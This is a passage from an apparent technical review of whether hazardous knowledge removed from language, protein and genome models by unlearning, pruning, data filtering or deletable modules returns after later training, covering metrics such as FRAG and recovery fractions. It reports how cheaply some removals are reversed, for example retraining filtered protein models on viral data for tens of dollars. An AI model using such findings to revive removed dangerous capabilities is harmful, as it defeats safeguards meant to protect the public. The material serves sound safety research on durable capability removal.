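$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

In general, the methods that moved the weights further resisted revival better. SCRUB moved them very little.

Siddiqui et al. also measured *linear mode connectivity*, which concerns the networks that lie between the two. They mixed the weights,

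$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u,$$

and tested the mixture as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. If accuracy holds up all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it drops in the middle, a barrier separates them. They found a barrier between the original network and the retrained one, and also for some of the more resistant methods, but none for SCRUB. Without a barrier, later training can probably drift back toward the original weights without passing through a stretch of worse predictions.

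To test these ideas, Siddiqui et al. built methods that push the network's weights away from their original values. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network on the retain set, and another rewards distance directly. Networks edited with either method resisted revival much better than those edited with earlier methods. A third method, which creates a barrier but moves the weights only a short way, was less effective, so they consider distance the more reliable sign. But it isn't a guarantee, because when they applied the distance-rewarding method to a network about twice as large without changing the settings, retraining revived the forgotten pictures.

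The shape of the loss around the edited weights may also matter. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that NPO tends to leave a language model at a *sharp minimum*, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. A short round of later training can therefore be enough to undo the removal. The survey also reports that NPO was much harder to reverse when combined with a procedure that favours flatter minima.

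### Which weights moved

Distance from the original model counts every change equally, including those unrelated to the removal. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B until it was nearly as far from the original as a model they had carefully pruned. The noisy model still scored 56.2% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, against 58.3% before, so the noise had removed almost nothing. Later training on the retain set didn't raise the score, because there was little to recover. A forecaster who looked only at the distance and the lack of recovery would have called this a durable removal.

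Chen and colleagues propose a score called the *Forget-Retain Alignment Gap*, or FRAG, which asks whether the edit changed the weights that matter for the removed material and left the others alone. Take a weight $W_{ij}$ that multiplies input $j$ of some layer. Let $x^f_j$ be the typical size of that input on forget-set text and $x^r_j$ its typical size on retain-set text. The weight's importance for each kind of text is

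$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j},$$

with a tiny constant in each denominator to prevent division by zero. If $D_{ij}$ is the square of the change that the edit made to the weight, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

For example, suppose two weights each have size 1. The first weight's input is four times as strong on forget-set text as on retain-set text, and the second weight's is the reverse, so $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. An edit that changes only the first weight, by 0.5, has cosines of 0.998 and 0.062 and a FRAG of about 0.94. An edit that changes both weights by 0.5 has two cosines of 0.75 and a FRAG of zero. The ranking by distance is reversed, with 0.5 for the first edit and 0.71 for the second.

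The score should predict durability because of how gradients work. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error signal at output $i$. If input $j$ is silent on the new training data, then $x_j = 0$ and the weight receives no gradient. A change that the removal made to that weight will survive the training. The linear model of regrowth behaves the same way when the harmless input is at right angles to the hazardous one.

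The argument applies to one weight at a time and one small step. Training can leave an edited weight unchanged and still restore the skill by changing other weights, as in the example of the single gate. Training in earlier layers can also activate an input that was initially inactive. Chen and colleagues measure the inputs on the original model, but later training starts from the edited model, where an edit such as RMU has changed the activations.

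FRAG also depends more on future data than it appears to, because it uses the retain set as a stand-in for that data. Encyclopedia articles may not activate an input that virology lectures activate strongly. A developer who already has the clinic notes could compute the score with them instead of the retain set. This seems a natural extension, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it. The calculation takes about 25 seconds on one graphics processor for a model with a billion weights, while their shortest trial training run takes about half an hour.

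### How well FRAG predicts recovery

Chen and colleagues tested the score mainly on TOFU's invented authors, with two Llama models of about one and three billion weights. They measured *extraction strength*, which is higher when the model must be given less of an answer to complete the rest word for word. At a strength of 0.7, the first 30% of the answer is enough. Recovery is the rise in extraction strength during later training.

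They report Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Across 30 edited models, the correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Six of these models were edited with Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which Chen and colleagues built on the same principle as FRAG. Across the other 24, the correlation was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

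The reported FRAG correlation of −0.74 is hard to reconcile with the results that Chen and colleagues list for each model. Ranking the same 24 models by their listed distances gives a correlation of −0.10, as reported. Ranking them by their listed FRAG scores gives only about −0.30, and no way of breaking the ties among rounded scores makes the correlation stronger than −0.4. The reported figure may come from a different version of the scores, and is best treated as provisional until someone resolves the difference.

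These correlations also concern training on both the forget and retain sets, which isn't benign training. Chen and colleagues chose this harder test because the gradient argument weakens once the forgotten text reactivates the silent inputs. The two kinds of training can give very different results. After RMU removed knowledge of 20 authors from the larger Llama model, training on the retain set alone raised extraction strength from 0.034 to 0.058, while training on both sets raised it to 0.810.

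Chen and colleagues do not report a correlation for retain-only training, but their averaged results allow a rough calculation of one. The smaller Llama model has seven edits. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Selective pruning is an earlier method that removes whole neurons.

| Edit | FRAG (in hundredths) | Distance | Rise in extraction strength after retain-only training |
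|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 0.875 | 0.198 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.569 | 0.134 |
| NPO | 0.000 | 0.748 | 0.089 |
| RMU | 0.004 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Selective pruning | 0.393 | 120.6 | 0.047 |
| FRP, protecting retained knowledge | 3.020 | 81.4 | 0.034 |
| FRP, without that protection | 3.159 | 111.5 | 0.024 |

From these rounded values, the Spearman correlation with the rise is about −0.68 for FRAG and −0.61 for distance, but seven edits are too few for that difference to mean anything. Both scores mostly separate the three pruned models, which recovered little, from the four dense edits. A yes-or-no label for whether the edit pruned weights correlates more strongly than either score, at −0.87. Within the dense group, FRAG mostly gets the order wrong. NPO has the lowest score but recovered least, and RMU has the highest but recovered most. For the larger Llama model, the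 same calculation gives −0.29 for FRAG and −0.50 for distance.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates selective edits from dense ones far better than it ranks the dense ones. A developer choosing between NPO and RMU would therefore learn little from it. Knowing which method was used is also not enough to predict whether the capability will return. In one set of their experiments, an RMU edit of the smaller model went from 0.056 to 0.291 after retain-only training. In another set, a different RMU edit that removed the same authors from the same model went only from 0.035 to 0.039. Two NPO edits differed in the same way.

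Results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions are closer to the case that worries developers. RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%, and training on the retain set alone raised it to 42.4%, a recovery fraction of 0.88. FRP lowered accuracy only to 34.4%, and the same training raised it to 37.6%, a fraction of 0.31. The pruned model regained less of its lost accuracy and ended with the lower score, even though RMU had initially lowered accuracy much more.

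### Models too damaged to recover

A model that has lost the ability to write sentences won't regain much hazardous knowledge from a short round of training. Ataee and Triantafillou found that such models can be mistaken for ones from which the knowledge was durably removed, and their TRIAGE framework includes a way to detect them.

Their main measure is the relative change in Fisher information between the original model and the edited one. Fisher information, the same average squared gradients used in *Task2Vec*, measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. They compute it on a sample of text and report the change separately for the removed material, neighbouring harmless material and general text.

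They then put 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B through the same relearning test on WMDP. The change in sensitivity on the removed material had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained, so models whose sensitivity had changed more tended to recover more. This seems to contradict the idea that moving further from the original is safer.

Three of the edited models had barely changed. They had lost almost none of the capability, so there was little to regain. Five had changed substantially on the removed material but little on general text, and they regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The edits had wrecked the last three models, which regained at most about one point. Their sensitivity on general text had changed by 11% to 15%, compared with about 2% or less in the other eight.

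Part of the 0.65 arises because recovery is measured in points, and a model that lost more accuracy has more to recover. RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on the removed questions by 48%, and another method, DPO, by only 9%. It would be fairer to compare the fraction of lost accuracy that each model recovers, or to compare models that have equal accuracy after removal. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) takes the second approach, using saved models with nearly identical accuracy after removal. It finds that models edited with a method that targets the minor components of the activations still recover less.

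But a model can collapse without losing the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 removal requests in a row to Yi-6B, using gradient ascent at three strengths. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, 9.1% and nearly zero in the three resulting models, and accuracy on retained text collapsed too. The researchers then trained each model on the forgotten text. Accuracy on that text returned to about 80% in the first two models, slightly above where it had started, but reached only 2.1% in the third.

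Before retraining, the second and third models had nearly the same test scores, but their activations differed. Xu and colleagues used several measures, including *centered kernel alignment*, which compares how two models arrange the same set of texts in their activations and equals 1 if the arrangements match. Another, *mean PCA distance*, measures how far the average activation at each layer has moved in the plane of the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most. This distance is then averaged over layers. After removal, it was about 10 and 12 in the two models that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 60 to 206 over four runs.

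So a small change can mean that the edit did nothing, a moderate change that it hid the knowledge, and a very large change that it destroyed the model. Before using any of these scores, a forecaster has to check the model's general ability and how much the removal lowered its score on hazardous knowledge.

### The same edit under different later training

Xu and colleagues also compared equal amounts of three kinds of later training data. Forgotten text restored performance fastest, while retained text from the same field and unrelated text restored it more slowly. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to bring performance back.

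Xu and colleagues found one promising exception, a method that updates only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 37.8%, and later training on retained text raised it only to 46.9%, a recovery fraction of 0.22. A stronger version of the edit lowered accuracy to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%, a fraction of 0.07. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but neither training run included any of the forgotten text. These are still the right tests for a company worried about benign training.

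The first of these edits had a mean PCA distance of 11.8 on the forgotten text, almost the same as one of the models that recovered completely when trained on forgotten text. A threshold set with one method and one kind of retraining therefore can't carry over to another. Xu and colleagues claim prediction only for a fixed amount and source of later data.

### Removed knowledge in the activations

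Another group of predictors tests whether the removed knowledge is still in the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder at each layer to produce the removed answers from the edited model's activations, then tests it on held-out material. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the knowledge was often still there, but the final stage of the model had mostly stopped responding to it.

A decoder can extract information that the model never uses. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) therefore favours a causal test, which copies activations from one model into another given the same text and checks whether the output changes. It also argues that most earlier diagnostics reveal leftover knowledge but don't give a score that developers could compare across removals.

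*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) computes such a score and compares it with the success of later attacks on models of up to seven billion weights. Attacks were more successful where more knowledge remained. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) addresses later training more directly, with a score called J-Access that reflects how close the hidden knowledge lies to the model's output. Closer knowledge should need less training to reconnect. Higher scores predicted faster recovery of the model as a whole, but not which facts would return. A publisher could therefore use J-Access to compare two edited models, but would still have to test the most dangerous facts one by one.

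J-Access became much less useful as a predictor when it was also the training target, because edits that directly minimised the score could lower it without deleting the knowledge. A developer should therefore keep at least one predictor out of the removal process. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the model was trained to pass the test.

Leftover knowledge makes revival possible, but harmless data won't necessarily cause it, as Rupa and Andy's tiny model illustrates. These scores are probably more useful for ruling revival out than for estimating how likely it is.

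### What durable edits cost

The most durable edits so far also tend to do the most damage to the model's other abilities. In the image experiments, the methods that best resisted revival had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. After the removal and later training on the retain set, the noise method scored 89.6% on test pictures and 58.6% on forgotten ones. A gentler method, which relies on long training with shrinking weights, scored 92.8% and 66.1%. The noise method therefore allowed 7.5 points less revival but was 3.2 points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

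FRP ranks the weights within each row of a weight matrix by their importance to the forget set, minus a penalty for importance to the retain set, plus a bonus for size so that the edit has some effect. It then sets the top-ranked few percent to zero. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP held WMDP cybersecurity accuracy at about 42% after retain-only training, compared with 55% for RMU. But the general exam score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, and later training raised it only to 70.7%.

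The strength of the pruning determines the tradeoff between retained ability and resistance to revival. Chen and colleagues varied this strength on the smaller Llama model after removing 20 TOFU authors. For comparison, a model that never learned those authors scores 0.593 on retained ability, and its extraction strength stays near 0.06 after retain-only training.

| Weights removed from the pruned layers | Retained ability after pruning | Extraction strength after retain-only training |
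|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.544 | 0.219 |
| 3% | 0.408 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.143 | 0.064 |

Only the heaviest pruning came close to the never-learned model, and it left very little of the model's ability. But damage alone doesn't explain the durability. When Chen and colleagues compared FRP with RMU at similar levels of retained ability, the pruned models recovered between 1.9 and 4.9 times less, although that test again included the forget set. The two edits that Xu and colleagues made with a selective method also did damage, lowering accuracy on retained text by 9.6 and 14.1 points.

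This loss is a problem for forecasting as well as for users, because a developer who has pruned away 12 points of general knowledge will want to train the model further to restore it. A durability score measured straight after pruning is therefore weak evidence of whether the capability will stay removed in the model that customers receive.

Some removals may do less damage to a model's other abilities. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They set at most one weight in 100,000 to zero. General ability stayed largely intact, although the models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests.

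They then fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, the harmless instruction dataset that had weakened refusals in earlier experiments. A classifier scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.036, 88% lower than the unpruned model's 0.300. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B scored 59% lower than its unpruned version, and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B only 32% lower. A selective edit can thus keep much of its effect through benign training, but the protection varied widely among just three models.

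The pruning removed a behaviour but left the underlying knowledge in place. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge with the same technique, using trivia questions, they couldn't do so without weakening the model's other abilities. Hazardous biology is also a body of facts, so removing it durably may weaken those abilities more than the results on harmful answers suggest.

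## Regrowth when the hazardous data were left out of pretraining

When a filter keeps the hazardous material out of pretraining, the model has no blocked or damaged skill for later training to restore. Benign data can therefore improve the model's hazardous skill only through transfer from what the model learns on other material.

FRAG and weight distance both compare an edited model with its original, so they don't apply to a model whose pretraining data were filtered. A forecaster instead needs to estimate how much the model will learn from the later data that also helps with the missing skill. The filtered model is already a control that never learned the skill, so any gain it makes during benign training is an estimate of this transfer.

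Real filters miss some hazardous text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by only 33%. Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from related harmless text and some from hazardous text that the classifier missed. Later training might build on fragments learned from the missed text to revive the capability, even in a model that its developer describes as filtered.

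### Filtered text models after harmless training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their filter started with a list of terms typical of the WMDP biology texts. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used only in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that could keep the harmless ones.

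The researchers had to fix the WMDP biology test before they could trust its results, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also scored some questions by the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the alternatives. On those questions, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

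O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they did the same with models whose biology knowledge they had suppressed with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The suppression quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that filtering had left little for general text to revive. The filtered models also resisted relearning much better than the suppressed ones when trained for up to 10,000 steps on the hazardous texts themselves.

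But WikiText is an easy test of transfer, because most of it has little to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models on medical articles or ordinary virology, the data a clinic would use. In their closest experiment, they trained filtered models on hazardous texts that a language model had rewritten with false facts, in one version by filling them with references to high-school cell biology. They hoped this would make the hazardous knowledge harder to learn later, but it often raised the biology scores.

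Training on false statements shouldn't teach a model correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text's resemblance to biology writing helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test, though the rewriting may also have left some true facts in place. Either way, a WMDP score can rise after training on biology text without a matching rise in hazardous knowledge. A forecast for the clinic notes should probably cover both forms of the test, since a gain that appears only when the model can compare the choices is weaker evidence of regrowth.

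Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim fits the WikiText result but is too strong as a general rule, because a model can build on what it knows about neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues are optimistic about filtering only for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus. They doubt that filtering works as well for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact.

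### Filtering single tokens

Hazardous sentences also appear in documents about other subjects, and a document-level filter must either keep those sentences or remove the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from learning it while preserving biology.

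The researchers filtered tokens in two ways. One leaves medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces the words with a placeholder, so they are never part of the model's input. The researchers measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about one thirtieth of the filtered model's training compute with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth with token replacement. Much of what a document filter leaves behind is evidently still useful for learning medicine.

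Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models on a general mix of multiple-choice questions so that they could be tested on medical exams. The filtered models scored near chance on two of the exams. This is mildly encouraging, because the effect of filtering was still visible after ordinary training. But there are no exam scores from before that training, so we can't tell how much it added. The models are also small, and even unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights were too weak for the exams to be informative.

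The direct test of durability measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token replacement needed 13 times as much text as one edited with RMU, but a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Filtering can therefore have a small advantage over unlearning if the filter is coarse.

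The RMU model's loss on medical text started much higher than the filtered models' but dropped almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. A sudden early change suggests that the capability was still present but blocked, so a developer who sees one in a supposedly filtered model has reason to check what the filter missed.

Labelling errors make it likely that filtering will miss some hazardous text. Rathi and Radford's best classifier labelled about 11% of tokens differently from their reference labels, and filtering became much less effective when they added more random errors. Setting the classifier to remove more text can compensate, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

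### Hazardous knowledge in a removable module

Filtering also requires a developer who wants a full version for vetted researchers to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, produce both versions in a single run. They build on *Gradient Routing* (2024), a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data, by adding a small module for each hazardous subject to every layer. Virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can delete the module before release.

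Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.78 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as a model trained on all the data did 78% of the way through its training. In a small test with children's stories, they used four story topics in place of hazardous subjects, then trained each model on a small sample of the removed stories.

| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics | After training on a sample of them |
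|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Deleted modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning after pretraining | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered model had never seen those topics, so its rise of 0.09 must come from new learning. The model with deleted modules rose by the same amount, which suggests that deletion left little hidden knowledge behind. The unlearned model, by contrast, recovered almost completely.

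How much of the capability remains after the modules are deleted depends on how often the hazardous data update the shared weights. When the data never updated them, the ratio was 0.69 after deletion and 0.78 after relearning. When the data always updated them, the ratio was 0.89 after deletion and 0.97 after relearning, close to the unlearned model's results. Developers have an incentive to allow some sharing, because sharing raised the ratio on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97. A model with deleted modules may therefore retain some of the capability, and a forecaster needs to know how strictly the developer separated the data.

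Modules have an advantage over filtering when labels are missing. With half the training data unlabelled, a 400-million-weight model trained on filtered data had a ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that module, so deleting it also removes what the model learned from that text.

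Roland and colleagues didn't test benign training, and they say they don't know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or erode the separation. They found that both filtering and modules suppressed the removed subjects more strongly as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. If so, a trial with a small model may not accurately predict how much transfer a large one will show.

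### Protein models trained without viruses

The most direct measurement of regrowth through transfer comes from protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained some models from scratch on data that included viral proteins and others on data that left them out, then gave both groups the same harmless training.

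A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings, much as a text model learns to predict words. Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a widely used open model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The unfiltered corpus had about 49.5 million protein sequences. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the corpus. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, about 0.1% of the corpus.

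The first test measured how well the models could fill in hidden letters in the sequences of unfamiliar viral proteins. The second measured how well they could predict the effects of mutations. A model ranks the possible changes to a protein, and its score is the Spearman correlation between that ranking and laboratory measurements. The third test concerned which parts of a folded protein touch each other.

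Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data lowered the 3-billion-weight model's average correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and barely changed its results on other proteins. In models of 150 million weights or fewer, the removal had no clear effect on this test, so a recovery fraction would be meaningless without a clear loss to recover.

The filter's effect grew with model size mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest models, the average viral correlation rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, or 36% as much. So even with no viral proteins in their training data, larger models got better at predicting viral mutations through transfer during pretraining, before any fine-tuning.

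Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the viral families they had left out. Average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models on both letter and mutation prediction. Computing for the largest model cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. By the same conversion, the 650-million-weight model cost about $15 and the 150-million-weight model little more than a dollar. Larger models learned more from each step but started further behind, so they needed more training to catch up.

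The cost doesn't include finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but might be much harder for other hazardous subjects. These runs also used the removed material itself, so they provide little evidence about whether benign training would revive the capability.

### Harmless fine-tuning of a filtered protein model

For the benign test, Maiwald and colleagues took the 3-billion-weight model pretrained with the broadest filter and fine-tuned it to predict laboratory results from 122 sets of measurements, called assays, on non-viral proteins. They then tested it on 18 assays of viral proteins. They kept related proteins together in either the training set or the test set, so the model couldn't score well just by having trained on a close relative of a test protein.

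The filtered model's average viral correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Before fine-tuning, the unfiltered model had scored 0.116 higher than the filtered one, or about 0.257. Harmless training had therefore closed 63% of the gap:

$$\frac{0.214 - 0.141}{0.257 - 0.141} \approx 0.63$$

This recovery fraction is for a filtered model. Neither its pretraining nor its fine-tuning included viral proteins, so the rise in the fraction isn't a revival of hidden knowledge.

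Much of the apparent return of viral skill may be a general improvement at predicting the effects of mutations, rather than new knowledge about viruses. The fine-tuning taught the model to rank mutations as laboratory assays do, which should help with any protein. On non-viral assays, the fine-tuned model scored 0.064 higher than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. The gain on viral assays was about as large, at 0.073.

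Maiwald and colleagues also gave the unfiltered model the same harmless training. That model improved too, and the filtered model still finished 0.091 below it. These figures imply that the unfiltered model's score rose from about 0.257 to 0.305. The filtered model gained more, 0.073 against 0.048, but remained well behind throughout the training.

With 13 viral assays added to the training data, the filtered model did somewhat better, reaching 0.236 and closing 82% of the original gap. Most of the recovery therefore came from training that any company working on ordinary proteins might do, and that a provider screening for viral data would have had no reason to stop.

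### Choosing the baseline

The figures of 63% closed and 0.091 remaining describe the same filtered model after the same training. They differ because they compare it with different versions of the unfiltered model. Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the filtered model's scores before and after benign training, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ the unfiltered model's scores. Then

$$\text{share of the hazard that returned} = \frac{F_1 - F_0}{U_0 - F_0}, \qquad \text{share of the filter's effect that remains} = \frac{U_1 - F_1}{U_0 - F_0}.$$

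A developer can compare the filtered model with $U_0$ to see whether it is now about as capable as the model the developer decided not to release, and with $U_1$ to see whether filtering still makes a difference once both models have had the same training. In this experiment, 63% of the lost performance had returned and 78% of the filter's effect remained. The shares add up to more than 100% because the unfiltered model also improved.

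The filtered model's score and the gap between the two models can change independently. If benign training raised both models' scores by 0.116, the filtered model would reach the unfiltered model's old score, but the filter would keep its full effect. If the training instead removed the unfiltered model's knowledge of viruses, its score could fall to that of the filtered model. The filter would then no longer make a difference, even though none of the hazardous capability had returned.

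A safety limit should use the fixed baseline, because a capable model is just as dangerous even if an unfiltered one would have been more capable. The comparison after equal training is better for deciding whether filtering is worth doing again. If quoted alone, the remaining gap could make a model look safer than it is, and the 63% could make a useful filter look nearly worthless.

A second set of assays, called EVEREST, shows how much the choice of assays matters. Maiwald and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on 16 of its viral assays, excluding any that appeared in the first benchmark or involved relatives of the viral proteins used in the mixed training.

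| After harmless fine-tuning | First benchmark | EVEREST |
|---|---|---|
| Original gap in correlation | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| Share of the gap closed, against the original unfiltered model | 63% | 33% |
| Gap to an unfiltered model with the same training | 0.091 | 0.123 |
| Share of the filter's effect remaining | 78% | 80% |

The share of the hazard that returned was about half as large on EVEREST as on the first benchmark, but the share of the filter's effect that remained was nearly the same. This is probably because the fine-tuning data came from the first benchmark, so both models learned more that helped on its tests. Calculated as before, the unfiltered model's gain on EVEREST was only about 0.02. A forecast of how far a hazard will return therefore depends heavily on how closely the later training resembles the test, even when neither contains removed material.

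These percentages are rough because the 16 EVEREST assays fall into only five groups of related proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues pretrained only one model for each size and corpus. They fine-tuned with LoRA for 3,000 steps, so training for longer or training the whole network might give a different result.

Few developers could make both comparisons, because they would need a second, unfiltered model of the same size. Training a smaller pair of models would cost less, but in the protein experiments the filter's effect on mutation prediction became clear only at 650 million parameters. A developer without an unfiltered model can still set its limit as an absolute score and measure how far the filtered model moves toward it.

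### Transfer varies by task

Other results from the same project suggest that general training will not erode every filter, although the benign run could suggest that it will. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the corpus of the 650-million-weight model, letter prediction became worse mainly for those families. Data on the remaining viruses did little to make up for the loss, so the models largely needed data from a particular family to predict its proteins well.

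When the largest model was trained without viral proteins, the retrovirus family accounted for about 78% of the loss in letter prediction. The unfiltered models had also predicted this family best. The pattern was similar for mutations, where the correlation fell by 0.342 on retrovirus assays but by only 0.018 on assays of the family that includes influenza. An average over all viruses can therefore hide how much the filter's effect differs between families.

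Some of these differences make biological sense. A protein's stability depends on physical rules that hold for all proteins, so a model can learn much about how mutations affect it from bacterial or human proteins. How mutations affect a virus's fitness, meaning its ability to multiply, depends more on the particular virus. In the two largest models, filtering did reduce performance more on viral fitness assays than on viral stability assays, although the assays also differ in other ways.

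The comparison between tasks is imperfect because the evidence on letter prediction comes from changes to the pretraining data, while the evidence on mutation prediction comes from fine-tuning on laboratory results. Maiwald and colleagues don't report how harmless fine-tuning changes letter prediction for viral proteins, which would be the natural check.

For a text model, the closest equivalent to one family's sequences may be a fact found only in specialist papers, such as a specific finding about one virus. Training on clinic notes is unlikely to teach the model that fact, but it could well improve the model's general reasoning about infections, which also helps with some hazardous questions. A forecaster should therefore expect more transfer on questions the model can work out than on questions that require recalling a specific result, and should forecast the two groups separately.

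### Genome models and the limits of proxies

Evo 2 is an open model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on excluded viral genomes, which improved some of the capabilities that the filter was meant to limit. This shows that the model can learn the missing material. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the experiment can't show what fraction of the lost capability came back, or separate the effect of the filter from the limits of the model.

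*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests Evo 2 before and after similar training, using its outputs and information in its hidden layers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites both studies as evidence that filtering an open model slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it. Both studies examine training on the excluded viruses, so they don't show what ordinary training on bacterial or plant genomes would do.

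None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Producing a dangerous virus would take laboratory skill, materials and many other decisions, as well as ranking mutations correctly. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet translates a change in correlation or prediction loss into biological risk for models of this kind. The rise from 0.141 to 0.214 recovers a large share of what the filter had removed, but it could mean a serious increase in danger or none.

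## Capabilities that depend on other skills

A hazardous task usually takes several skills, most of which are also useful for harmless work. To break into a computer system, for example, a model may have to read unfamiliar code, notice a flaw in it, write a program that exploits the flaw, and debug that program when it fails. Software companies want models that can do nearly all of this. OpenAI points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to patch them or from an attacker. If a removal works mainly by weakening one of these general skills, ordinary training will probably undo it.

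### What it means for one skill to depend on another

In a diagram of skills, an arrow from debugging to hacking can mean three things. It may mean that a model uses debugging when it hacks, which a researcher could test by disabling the model's debugging and checking whether its hacking gets worse. It may mean that a model learns to hack faster if it also trains on debugging, which a researcher could test by comparing training runs with and without debugging. Or it may mean that no model can hack unless it can debug. This last claim is the hardest to establish, because a model that fails with one method may succeed with another.

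A skill can help someone learn another skill without being used in it afterward, and it can be used without being necessary. A child who counts on her fingers may learn mental arithmetic sooner and then never use her fingers again. A programmer may use a debugger every day and still be able to work without one.

If hacking requires debugging, a model that can't debug can't hack until it relearns debugging. If the model only happens to use debugging when it hacks, it may find another way to hack. Whether debugging helps a model learn hacking faster matters less for predicting regrowth, because that describes training on both skills, and benign training leaves out hacking. A forecaster needs to know whether training on debugging alone makes the model better at hacking.

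### A task with four steps

Suppose a task has four steps, and an edited model succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the steps are independent, it completes the task about 15% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \approx 0.15$$

Harmless training then raises the last probability to 0.7, so the model completes the task 51% of the time, even if the training data never mentions the task.

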